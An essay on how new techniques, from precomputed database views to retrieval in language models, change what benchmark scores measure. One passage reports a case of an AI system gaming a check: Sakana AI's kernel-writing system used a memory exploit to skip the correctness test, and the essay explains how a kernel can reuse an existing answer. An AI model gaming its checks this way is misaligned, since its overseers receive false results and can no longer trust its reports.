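# When a new method changes what a capability metric is measuring

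## What a capability score measures and what must stay fixed

A capability metric is a number, obtained by set rules, that people use to track how capable AI systems are. Most come from benchmarks, which consist of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers as a percentage. Researchers, companies and forecasters plot these percentages over time and treat the line as a record of progress. In doing so, they assume that the newest systems reach their answers in roughly the same way as the oldest ones did.

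Two systems might each score 90 percent on the same chemistry exam, one by working out the answers from what it learned in training and the other by finding the matching questions in a store of past papers and copying the answers. On a question that nobody has set before, the first system would probably still do well, but the second would have no answer to copy.

The metric here is the exam percentage. The target ability is what people want the metric to stand for, in this case competence in chemistry. The mechanism is how a system produces its correct answers, whether by computing them, recalling them or looking them up. The test conditions are everything the tester allows besides the model itself, including tools, web access, time, number of attempts, memory and computing budget. The two systems share a metric and a target ability but differ in mechanism, because the test conditions let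 one of them use a store of old papers.

### Does the score reflect the ability?

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute, such as anxiety or the ability to plan experiments, that test performance is assumed to reflect. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so a tester who interprets a score as a measure of one needs evidence for that interpretation. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the interpretation.

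Their worked example shows what such evidence looks like. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A psychologist proposes that the test measures proneness to anxiety. It might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing. The psychologist then finds that the scores correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together, these results make anxiety look like a good explanation and ambition a poor one, though a new finding could change that.

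AI benchmarks need the same kind of argument but often lack one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity. It splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a scoring rule. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. Scores can keep rising even if the task stops measuring the phenomenon or the scoring rule stops measuring success at the task.

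A single total can also mix two mechanisms. MMLU, a widely used exam, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated the difficulty of every question from the answers of 1,000 openly available models and concluded that the total mainly tracks recall of facts and, to a lesser extent, reasoning. About 78 percent of the questions lie outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. By their estimate, picking the top 50 models by total score for a job heavy in reasoning would miss roughly 22 percent of the models that do best on the science and mathematics questions.

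Their evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. They report a correlation of 0.965 between ability on the two groups of questions, but the groups only roughly separate reasoning from recall, with college biology in one and formal logic in the other. Two abilities that rise together across a thousand models also may not continue to do so. A method that improves only recall would raise the total score without improving reasoning.

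### Do equal scores mean equal ability?

A trend line compares many test takers, and for that a tester needs more than a sensible test. Measurement invariance is the condition that test takers of equal ability can expect the same scores whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, take the formal definition from a 1993 paper by the psychometrician Meredith. Write X for the score, ξ for the underlying ability and g for the group. Invariance holds if

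F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every ability level y and every group g, where F is the distribution of scores. In words, once a tester knows how able someone is, learning which group that person comes from should not change the score the tester expects.

Giving people calculators is enough to break the condition. Suppose a test of arithmetic by hand has 100 questions, and a person can work out a share *a* of them unaided. Without a calculator, that person scores 100*a* on average. Half the test-takers are then given calculators. Anyone who can press the keys can use one to answer 60 of the questions, but it doesn't help with the other 40, which ask for exact fractions. People with calculators therefore score 60 + 40*a*.

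| Ability at hand arithmetic (*a*) | Score without a calculator | Score with a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 92 |

A score of 80 now means an ability of 0.8 for someone without a calculator and 0.5 for someone with one. Subtracting a fixed bonus will not correct this, because the calculator adds 48 points for the weakest person in the table and 12 for the strongest. It also shrinks the differences between people, so the step from 0.5 to 0.8 is worth 30 points without a calculator and 12 with one. Readers can convert one column into the other if they know who had a calculator and know the 60 and the 40, but they can't do it from the scores alone. A chart of benchmark results that leaves out each system's tools gives them only the scores.

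Organizations that test people treat a change in what a test measures as an administrative matter. Applicants to the US armed forces take an aptitude test called the ASVAB, and one sample question is to find the square root of 27/3. In *The Use of Calculators on the ASVAB* (2018), the military's Office of People Analytics explained that the question tests whether applicants can divide, take a root and do the steps in the right order, and that a calculator gives the answer to someone who can't do any of these. Some military jobs also still require arithmetic by hand in the field. The office therefore advised against allowing calculators. It added that allowing them wouldn't produce more eligible recruits, because its staff would have to re-standardize the test to make scores with and without calculators interchangeable, which would cancel any gain. Re-scaling a machine learning benchmark this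 way would require a framework for building and validating benchmarks as measuring instruments, and Sühr and colleagues know of no widely adopted one.

An aid can do less damage than the arithmetic above implies. Berry (2024) ran an experiment in which 254 Canadian military recruits took a problem-solving test with or without a calculator. The calculator made several questions easier, but scores correlated with other tests of cognitive ability about equally well in both conditions. The evidence on whether scores still matched outside criteria was mixed. The clearest change was that recruits who depended more on calculators tended to score higher than the rest when they had one and lower when they did not.

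Invariance can fail between AI models even when none of them uses a tool. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, as Sühr and colleagues point out, so a developer can raise a model's average score by training it further on legal material, without making it more capable in general.

### Block's lookup machine

All these examples involve limited tests. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, argues that the mechanism would still matter however searching the test was. Block was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In its most careful form, the idea is that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types.

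Block's counterexample is a machine that has this capacity by storage alone. Only a finite number of sentence sequences can fit into an hour of typing. A very large team of programmers lists every sequence that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies make sense, and the machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. Every reply is sensible because a programmer thought of it beforehand. Block says the machine itself "has the intelligence of a toaster" and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

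He is careful about how far this goes. He also imagines Martians who behave just as people do but whose minds turn out to run on quite different principles, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. An unfamiliar mechanism is no disqualification. The lookup machine fails because its processing is so meagre, though Block admits that he cannot define the richness it lacks. (François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, later defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and a finished table acquires none.)

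The usual objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because the view he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

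The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed repairing the criterion by counting sensible replies as intelligence only if the system produces them without an exponentially growing search, in which each extra step multiplies the computing required. Block replied that this condition concerns what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it concedes his point.

Block seems to be right about the concept, but the size objection still matters for practical testing because the size of the table needed is evidence about how a system works. A system that converses well for an hour on any subject cannot be using a complete table of conversations, since no such table would fit in the universe. A fixed benchmark, however, can be answered from a very small table. MMLU's questions have four options each, so the whole answer key takes two bits per question, or about 3.5 kilobytes.

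### Three ways a new method can raise a score

Arguments about surprising results often run together three situations that call for different responses.

Sometimes the new method is part of the target ability, or at least doesn't interfere with it. In *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, the psychologist Benjamin Lovett (2023) separates target skills, which a test sets out to measure, from access skills, such as being able to see the page or hold a pencil. Help with an access skill makes the score more accurate, while help with a target skill spoils it. GSM8K's makers wanted to measure reasoning and gave their model a calculator, because arithmetic slips would have obscured how well it reasoned. A calculator would ruin the ASVAB question but is harmless in GSM8K because the two tests have different targets. If the target is a practical job, such as getting an engineering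 calculation right, using a calculator is part of doing the job well.

Other methods earn the points but work only under the conditions of the test. In another of Block's examples, a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, white on one board and black on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. He plays superbly without having been given any answers in advance, but he would be helpless against a single opponent. Bean and colleagues describe how the same result develops more slowly when many teams compete on one popular benchmark and keep the techniques that suit that benchmark in particular.

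In a leak, the test's questions or answers reach the system, through its training data or during the test, and it repeats them. This can happen even when developers act in good faith, and outsiders have trouble detecting it. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and found that models from at least one of the companies had passed 80 percent on 27. They wrote that it was "generally unknown" whether better models or contaminated data had driven such scores.

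Testers can tell these situations apart by changing one thing at a time. If they write new questions of the same kind, the points that came from a leak disappear. Jones's method still works in new games, since he can relay any game, but it fails when the tester takes away the second grandmaster. A method that is part of the ability still works on new questions and in the work that the test represents, as long as the tool is available there too. Much of the honest disagreement is about that last condition. A score earned with a calculator can be good evidence about an engineer, who always has one at a desk, but poor evidence about a soldier, who may not have one in the field.

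When a new method raises a score, one question is whether the result continues the trend in earlier scores or marks a discontinuity, meaning a jump well above that trend. Researchers measure a discontinuity in years of progress at the old rate. If the tools changed between two results, the score may have jumped while the ability it is meant to measure improved as slowly as before. Banning the new tools can mislead in the other direction by hiding a real gain in what people can do with the system.

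The other question is who decides what must stay fixed. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whose position Sühr and colleagues present as the main alternative to their own, sees benchmarks as contests in which any approach is acceptable if it improves the score. There is evidence that such contests rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracies changed but their order did not. Sühr and colleagues answer that the order holds only among models that learned from the same data, which is rarely the case once a new method arrives. Hardt would judge what counts by the contest's written rules. The Office of People Analytics started instead from how the score would be used, and refused calculators because of the jobs its recruits would do. Both approaches have trouble with a tool that nobody anticipated when the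 rules were written or the use was chosen. Someone then has to decide whether to allow the tool after the result is known, and that person may well have a stake in the result.

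## Database speed tests and answers computed in advance

Database companies faced such a decision in early 1999 about a test of their own products. They belonged to the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body that writes the rules for database speed tests and whose members included Oracle, IBM, Microsoft and Sun. One of its tests, TPC-D, dated from April 1995 and covered decision support, which means answering complicated business questions from a large store of company records. For example, a manager might ask how much revenue came from customers who bought from suppliers in their own country.

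TPC-D was meant to measure speed on ad hoc queries, which are questions that the people who set up the database did not expect. A standard test can only imitate such queries. The council printed all 17 TPC-D queries in the specification, and only details such as dates changed between runs. Vendors therefore knew the questions in advance, so TPC-D could indicate speed on unexpected queries only as long as that knowledge gave vendors little advantage.

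### The Power score

To earn a Power score, a company loaded the database and then timed 19 steps: the 17 queries, one after another, and two updates that added and deleted sales records. The score came from the geometric mean of the 19 times, which is the 19th root of their product:

Power = 3600 × SF / (t₁ × t₂ × … × t₁₉)^(1/19)

Here each *t* is a time in seconds and SF is the database size in gigabytes, which is 1,000 for the results below. In the second version of the specification, from the TPC (1998), the list grew to 22 queries and the root became the 24th.

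When a score is based on a geometric mean, halving the time of a one-second query raises it by the same factor as halving the time of a one-hour query. Suppose all 19 steps take the same time, and a new method makes 10 of them 100 times faster. The score rises by a factor of 100^(10/19), or about 11.3, but the total time falls by only about half because the other nine steps take as long as before.

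To limit extreme ratios between query times, the rules set a minimum of 1/1,000 of the slowest query's time, and the scorer raised any shorter time to that minimum.

### Materialized views

The new method was the materialized view, a table of results that the database computes before anyone asks for them. If a manager at a chain of shops with a billion sales records wants total sales by region for 1997, the database ordinarily reads the records, picks out the ones from 1997 and adds them up for each region.

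With a materialized view, the database does most of this work while loading the data. It adds up the sales for every region and month and stores the totals, which take up 840 rows for ten regions and seven years. When the manager runs the same query as before, the database detects that the stored totals can answer it and reads 120 of those rows instead of a billion records. When new sales come in, the database also updates the totals, which takes extra time but keeps the answers correct.

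In the tuning manual for its Oracle8i database, Oracle suggested that five or six well-written views might serve twenty common queries. But if the manager asks about sales by colour, the table of regions and months doesn't contain the answer, and the database has to go back to the billion records.

### What the vendors published

Oracle and Sun published results on the same model of Sun computer before and after the change. The TPC's *Sun Starfire Ultra Enterprise 10000 using Oracle8* (1998) records an April 1998 run on 64 processors. The TPC's *Sun Starfire Enterprise 10000 using Oracle8i* (1999) records a February 1999 run, also on 64 processors, but with a clock speed about a fifth higher. Another TPC sheet with the same title, from January 1999, covers a machine with the same processors and memory as the February one.

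| | April 1998 | January 1999 | February 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power score | 8,870.6 | 70,343.7 | 121,824.7 |
| Query 1 (seconds) | 3,616.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Query 5 (seconds) | 1,315.5 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Query 9 (seconds) | 2,073.4 | 588.3 | 593.1 |
| Query 14 (seconds) | 94.2 | 94.7 | 0.5 |
| Whole run | 4 h 42 min | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 37 min |
| Loading the data | 27 h 2 min | 38 h 2 min | 46 h 59 min |

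Query 1 became 18,000 times faster, which no processor upgrade of that size could explain. The sheets do not list the structures that Oracle stored, but the times fit the account that Kim Shanley, the council's administrator, gave that March. In *TPC Benchmark Status*, Shanley (1999) explained that several query times had fallen nearly to zero because vendors now computed totals in advance, which moved much of the work into the loading phase. The Power score does not include loading time.

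Between April and February the score rose almost 14-fold, while the whole run became only about three times faster. Five queries that now finished in under a second account for a factor of 5.7 in the score's rise, and the other 14 steps together account for a factor of 2.4. The limit on extreme ratios made little difference. It raised three of the five query times to 0.6 seconds, and without it the February score would have been about 13 percent higher.

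The step from January to February is even stronger evidence, because the processors and memory stayed the same. The score rose 73 percent in under a month, and nearly all of the gain came from queries 5, 8 and 14. Query 9 got no faster, and loading took nine hours longer.

Oracle also built a publicity campaign on the test. It offered a million dollars to anyone who could show that Microsoft's competing database, SQL Server, could finish Query 5 in no more than 100 times Oracle's best published time of 71.5 seconds. A challenger had to run the complete one-terabyte test in front of a certified auditor, according to the terms reposted by Oracle FAQ (1999), a website for Oracle's users. The columnist Michael Otey pointed out in *All's Fair?* (1999) that Oracle had picked a query that benefited from materialized views.

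*A Benchmark Battle Broadens* (Enterprise Systems Journal, 1999) reports that IBM then ran Query 5 in less than a second on a 128-processor system costing $6.1 million, compared with $9.7 million for Oracle's. Microsoft answered in March, after the contest had closed, using a separate product that also computes summaries in advance. It took 1.075 seconds on a four-processor server, and Microsoft (1999) put the price at $600,000. Otey acknowledged that this was not a valid TPC-D result, since the rules did not allow that product, but he thought it was a fair reply because Oracle had followed the test's rules while defeating its purpose.

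By February, Oracle's time on Query 5 had fallen to 0.7 seconds, about 100 times faster than the record it had challenged others to approach. A 64-processor machine and a four-processor one now took roughly a second each. Query 5 times no longer reflected the large difference in power between the two machines, because both had done most of the computing before the query was run.

### One test becomes two

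Shanley reported general agreement on the council that the technique was valuable to customers and that TPC-D had helped bring it to market. A company that prints the same sales report every Monday benefits greatly if the report takes a second instead of an hour, and it can accept a longer data load over the weekend.

This is also why the council's rule against cheating did not settle the matter. The specification prohibits a "benchmark special", a product or technique whose main purpose is to improve test results without any matching use in the real world. Materialized views had plenty of real uses, but they lacked a connection to the ability that TPC-D was supposed to measure, and the rule did not cover that.

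The council could have left the test alone. Shanley defended the existing results as fairly comparable because every vendor worked under the same rules and was free to use the new technique. That is a good argument for comparing two vendors in the same month, but not for comparing a 1998 score with a 1999 score to see how much better databases have become at hard, unexpected questions. The queries that still took several seconds or more give a rougher but better idea of that improvement. Excluding Query 8, which fell from 363 seconds to 14, there are eleven such queries, and the typical one became about 3.3 times faster between April and February. Even that figure may overstate the improvement, since some of these queries may also have used stored results.

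In February 1999 the council concluded that it was trying to represent two different kinds of work with one test, TPC-D, and its members then voted by the required two-thirds majority to replace TPC-D. Shanley described the two replacements, TPC-H and TPC-R, in the May issue of the newsletter. TPC-H was for ad hoc questions and barred any structure that computed answers while the data loaded. TPC-R was for business reports, where the database's managers know the questions in advance, and it allowed such structures. The two tests used the same database and formulas, but the council told people not to compare their scores.

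Companies need databases that handle both routine reports and new questions quickly. Specialists at the council's April meeting said that a fast routine report leads people to ask new questions, for which nobody has prepared answers. A buyer therefore needs a test of ad hoc speed to see how long those follow-up questions take, as well as a test of reporting speed to see how much precomputed answers help with the reports they run every week.

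Vendors showed much more interest in TPC-H than in TPC-R. *The Making of TPC-DS* (Nambiar and Poess, 2006) says that TPC-R "never attracted any notable attention", and the council withdrew that test in January 2006. TPC-H accumulated many results and was still one of the council's current tests in October 2024, when *Introduction to Fair-Use TPC Benchmarking Kits* (markwkm, 2024) presented it to database developers.

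Although TPC-H bans stored answers, its 22 queries are public, so engineers know them in advance. Nambiar and Poess, who worked for Hewlett-Packard and Oracle, wrote that engineers could tune their software to those queries and raise the score artificially. They also pointed out that real companies keep summary tables, so the ban made the test less like the work it represents.

Their paper describes a successor, TPC-DS, that puts both kinds of question into one test. It has 99 queries instead of 22 and models a retailer that sells through shops, a catalogue and a website. Vendors may build elaborate stored results for the catalogue data, but only basic aids for the shop and website data. The Register's *New standard test of Big Data bang per system buck rolls out* (2012) described this restriction when TPC-DS finally came out that year. The TPC (2024) has kept updating the test and released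 a fourth version in November 2024.

### Caching in tests of AI hardware

Designers of AI speed tests have the same problem, since a computer can answer a repeated request from storage faster than it can run a model. MLPerf, a family of tests from the industry group MLCommons, includes tests of how quickly a system runs a trained model on images or text. In its closed division, every company runs the same model as the reference version, while the open division permits a different model or retraining (MLCommons, *Benchmark Suite Results*). The closed division therefore compares hardware and software with the model held fixed. Open results show what else is possible but are not directly comparable, according to AIwire (2025).

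A speed test that specifies which model to use must also ensure that the system runs it. MLPerf's test program draws inputs from a library at random, with replacement, so the same image can appear repeatedly in a run of thousands. A system that stored its earlier answers could look up the repeats instead of running the model. Version 0.5 of MLPerf's inference rules (MLPerf, 2019) therefore prohibited storing queries, their parameters or any intermediate results for reuse. The rules also barred companies from merging identical queries, building in information about the test data, or using techniques that speed up a fixed-length test but would not help a service that runs all day.

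A commercial service might sensibly store its answers to popular requests, so MLPerf, like TPC-H, gives up some realism by not rewarding this. The resulting measurement is clearer, because how often requests repeat depends on the customers, and a test that rewarded storage would partly measure how often its random draw selected the same image.

### GPU code that reused an existing answer

In TPC-D the database did the work before the clock started, but in a February 2025 case involving the Japanese company Sakana AI, some of the fast programs may have done no work at all. Sakana had built a system called the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write many versions of a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor (GPU), and keeps the fast ones. The company announced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for machine learning.

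Outside researchers tried and failed to confirm the speed-ups. Sakana AI then issued a correction, which the article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes. The system had found a memory exploit in the testing code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and it could find other loopholes in the tasks. The company said it had since closed many of them.

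One such exploit reuses an answer that already exists. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, written by the makers of a widely used test for AI-written kernels, lists it among the common ways models get around the task. The testing software runs a trusted version of the program to get the right answer, which stays in memory. The new kernel computes nothing, but the checker reads the old answer from the same place and accepts it. The output is correct and the measured time is very short. Unlike a materialized view, this has no value to a customer, who would have no trusted version running alongside to supply the answers.

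Sakana AI's researchers later introduced a stricter test in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that existing tests had exploitable loopholes and too little variety in their conditions, and their new test checks kernels in more varied situations. They still report kernels that beat PyTorch in practical applications, but the abstract no longer includes the claim of a 10- to 100-fold gain.

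The Stanford lab recommends comparing every result with the hardware's maximum speed. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and an Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used. A kernel that does all this arithmetic therefore needs at least about 0.14 milliseconds. The check catches only impossibly fast programs, and the lab found that new exploits kept appearing after it had fixed the known ones, so it also advises people to read the code behind any unusually high score.

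## Language-model prediction scores and text lookup

Before exam scores became the usual way to compare language models, researchers compared how well the models predicted text. A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To test a model, researchers run it on text kept out of its training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They summarize those probabilities as perplexity, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

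### What perplexity measures

For a text of *n* words, w₁ to wₙ, the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

A model's loss on a word is −ln P, measured in nats, where P is the probability the model gave that word. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, and the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. *Evaluating NLP* uses bits instead of nats, so a model that needs 8 bits per word has a perplexity of 2⁸, or 256.

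Researchers had good reasons to treat this number as a measure of how well a model had learned language. Predicting the next word well requires factual knowledge after "the capital of Norway is" and grammar after "the keys to the cabinet", because the verb has to be plural. The model with the lowest possible perplexity would be the closest match to the process that produced the text. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, note that models with low perplexity also do well on many other tasks after only a few examples, which they attribute to the models' capacity both to memorize text and to combine information from many sources.

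Prediction scores only ever loosely matched the ability they were meant to measure. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* describes two experiments in which people were consistently worse at the task than relatively small language models. At the time, most researchers still thought people were better than language models at answering questions and writing code.

Prediction scores are still in use. *Parameter Golf* describes a 2026 OpenAI contest scored in bits per byte. This metric is related to perplexity, but it divides the total loss by the length of the original text, so it doesn't depend on how a model splits up words. A model that gives every possible byte equal probability scores 8, and lower is better. OpenAI's baseline scored 1.2244, and in six weeks entrants lowered that to 1.0565 through better algorithms.

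Most of the older results come from two text collections. Penn Treebank consists of Wall Street Journal articles, with 929,000 words for training and 82,000 for the test. WikiText-103 has 103 million words of Wikipedia for training. In the ordinary test, training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and they stay fixed during the test. Three methods lowered perplexity by relaxing those test conditions or adding something to the model.

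### Learning from the test text

The first method exploits the fact that a word is much more likely to appear in a document if it has already appeared there. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) gives the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8 percent of the words on Wikipedia's page about tigers but 0.0037 percent of the words in Wikipedia as a whole.

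The neural cache is a memory of recent text. As the network processes each word, it computes a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. The cache stores each vector with the word that followed it. To predict the next word, the system compares the current vector with the stored ones and gives extra probability to the words that followed the most similar ones. The cache requires no training, and anyone can add it to a finished model. On WikiText-103, a cache of 2,000 words lowered the perplexity of an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, from 48.7 to 40.8. On Penn Treebank, the cache lowered perplexity from 82.3 to 72.1.

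Another of their experiments shows where the gain comes from. LAMBADA is a set of passages from novels in which people can guess the last word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. In more than 83 percent of the passages in its development set, the missing word appears earlier in the passage. The cache lowered perplexity on this set from 4,088 to 138. On a control set where only 14 percent of passages contain the word, it raised perplexity from 94 to 129. The network's knowledge of English was the same in both cases, and the score improved or worsened depending on how often the missing word appeared earlier in the passage.

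Using recent words to predict the next ones is a legitimate part of reading, since a good reader expects an article about tigers to keep mentioning tigers. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can do much of this without a cache because they can refer directly to earlier words in the text. When other researchers added a cache of recent words to a Transformer in 2019, its perplexity on WikiText-103 fell only from 18.65 to 18.27, a reduction of 2 percent, compared with 16 percent for an LSTM.

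Dynamic evaluation goes further and keeps training the model during the test. In the version that Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, developed, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model predicts a short segment of the test text, five words long in the word-level experiments, and the tester records the loss.
2. The system computes how each weight should change to make that segment more probable, and adjusts the weights slightly.
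3. The adjusted model predicts the next segment, and so on to the end.

Another term in the update pulls the weights back toward their original values, so recent text affects them more than older text.

The model predicts each word before it trains on that word, so the result is a valid probability for the whole text. The procedure lowered the perplexity of a strong LSTM from 57.7 to 51.1 on Penn Treebank. Perplexity fell further, from 66.1 to 44.3, on WikiText-2, a collection that keeps its articles in order.

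By the end of such a test, however, the model has trained on nearly all of the test text, so its score reflects both what it had learned beforehand and how quickly it adapts. On WikiText-2, a plain LSTM scored 103.4 with fixed weights, far behind the stronger model's 66.1. With dynamic evaluation the plain LSTM scored 59.8, so a chart that compared this with the stronger model's fixed-weight score would put the weaker model ahead.

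Researchers never settled on one way to report scores from models that adapt to the test data. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) argues that dynamic evaluation is the fairer way to compare language models with file-compression programs, which have no separate training and test data and predict everything once. The keeper of a 2018 results page, *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models*, left out any method that used statistics from the test data, including caches. NLP Progress' *Language modeling* kept such results and marked the ones from dynamic evaluation with an asterisk. The asterisk seems best because it keeps the information and lets readers compare scores obtained the same way. Which score matters more depends on the use. A model that adapts could help someone who works on one long document for a week, but it has almost nothing to adapt to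 when someone new asks a single short question.

Dynamic evaluation also helped less on a strong Transformer. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models*, Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2019) applied it to Transformer-XL and lowered the model's WikiText-103 perplexity from 18.1 to 16.4, or about 9 percent. They took the smaller gain as a sign that Transformers were already somewhat better than earlier networks at picking up recurring patterns.

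### Looking up similar passages

The cache and dynamic evaluation both draw on the test document. The third method, kNN-LM, draws on a store of other text. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built the store from the model's own training data. For each of the 103 million words in the WikiText-103 training set, it holds the network's vector for the preceding text and the word that came next. During the test, the system finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the current one (the "k nearest neighbours" of the name) and turns the words that followed them into a second set of probabilities, in which closer matches count for more. It then mixes the two sets:

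p(word) = λ × p_lookup(word) + (1 − λ) × p_model(word)

Here λ is the weight on lookup, and 0.25 worked best on WikiText-103. Suppose the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.1 and lookup gives it 0.5. The mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the loss on that word falls from 2.30 to 1.61 nats. If every word in a text improved this way, perplexity would drop from 10 to 5 without any change to the network's weights.

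Lookup can also raise the loss. When none of the retrieved passages continues with the correct word, p_lookup is zero, the mixture probability falls to 0.075 and the loss rises to 2.59. A successful lookup lowers the loss by 0.69 nats and a failed one raises it by 0.29, so one success offsets a little more than two failures.

On WikiText-103, the method lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, and to 15.79 when combined with a cache of recent words. The store contained only text the network had already trained on. Lookup helped most with names, facts and near-duplicates of training sentences, all of which a network has trouble storing in its weights.

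In a further experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues trained one model on 100 million words of Wikipedia and another on about 3 billion. The first had a perplexity of 19.59 and the second 15.17. When the first model could look up text in the 3 billion words, its perplexity fell to 13.73, better than that of the model trained on all of them. In another experiment, a store of books lowered a Wikipedia-trained model's perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, though a model trained on books scored 11.89. These gains would disappear if the models were tested without their stores.

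kNN-LM does more than copy text. When the researchers replaced it with a model that matches exact sequences of words, perplexity improved by only about 0.2 points. The method depends on the network having learned that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should be continued in the same way. Some of the improvement also doesn't come from the store. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports ablations, in which researchers change or remove one component at a time, and found that combining two of the network's internal representations of the text recovered 55 percent of the gain without retrieval.

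### RETRO and copied text

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind then tried lookup on a much larger scale in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021). Their model, RETRO, divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches a store of 1.75 trillion tokens for similar passages and fetches them along with the text that followed them. The network uses these passages to predict the next chunk. RETRO's network is trained to use what it retrieves, whereas in kNN-LM the lookup only adjusts the finished predictions. A RETRO model with 7.5 billion weights outperformed models with 178 billion and 280 billion weights on most parts of the Pile, a varied text collection.

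The WikiText-103 results depended heavily on what was in the store.

| Store | Size in tokens | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| C4, a collection of web pages | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| A tenth of the full store | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| Full store | 1,792 billion | 3.92 |

A perplexity of 3.92 is so low that it should arouse suspicion. Borgeaud and colleagues had removed WikiText-103's test articles from their copy of Wikipedia, along with any training document that closely resembled a test document. But people copy Wikipedia all over the web, and the researchers acknowledged that partial copies had slipped through and accounted for some of the improvement. A little arithmetic shows how far copying could go. Perplexity is the inverse of a geometric mean, so, as with the Power score in TPC-D, very large gains on some items can move the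 total a long way. If RETRO predicted 56 percent of the words with certainty by copying them, and did no better than before on the rest, its perplexity would fall from 22.96 to about 3.9. (This assumes that the copied words were of average difficulty.)

Leaked test text can't explain all of RETRO's gains. The researchers also found consistent gains on Wikipedia articles that people had written or heavily edited in September 2021, after the team had collected its data. They then measured how much text each test chunk shared with its retrieved passages. RETRO exploited shared text more than an ordinary model did, but it still had an advantage on chunks that shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with those passages. They concluded that RETRO both copied text from the store and drew more general knowledge from it.

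Norlund and colleagues doubted the second half of that conclusion, because a chunk with little overlap can still contain a few copied tokens. They rebuilt a smaller RETRO and looked at single tokens instead of chunks. For each token in the test text, they counted how many consecutive tokens, ending with that one, also appeared in a retrieved passage. A count of zero meant the token appeared in no retrieved passage. They compared the loss on each token with retrieval switched on and off.

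Retrieval lowered the total loss by 11 percent. The reduction was 42 percent on code, which programmers often reuse word for word, and 3 percent on Wikipedia. Nearly all of the overall reduction came from tokens that overlapped with the retrieved text. When five consecutive tokens matched, the average loss was 6 percent of the loss on tokens with no match. On tokens with no match, retrieval made the predictions slightly worse on balance.

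This is strong evidence that RETRO gained by copying, but weaker evidence about whether the copying was illegitimate. The way Norlund and colleagues sorted the tokens partly guarantees the result, because a lookup system that finds the right article and takes Norway's capital from it will also gain on a word that appears in the retrieved text. Many people want such a system to copy facts from relevant sources. In Borgeaud and colleagues' own test on factual questions, an ordinary model answered 30.4 percent correctly from its weights, and RETRO answered 45.5 percent correctly with passages from Wikipedia. The rebuilt model was also small, and it used about 2.5 percent as much data as the original.

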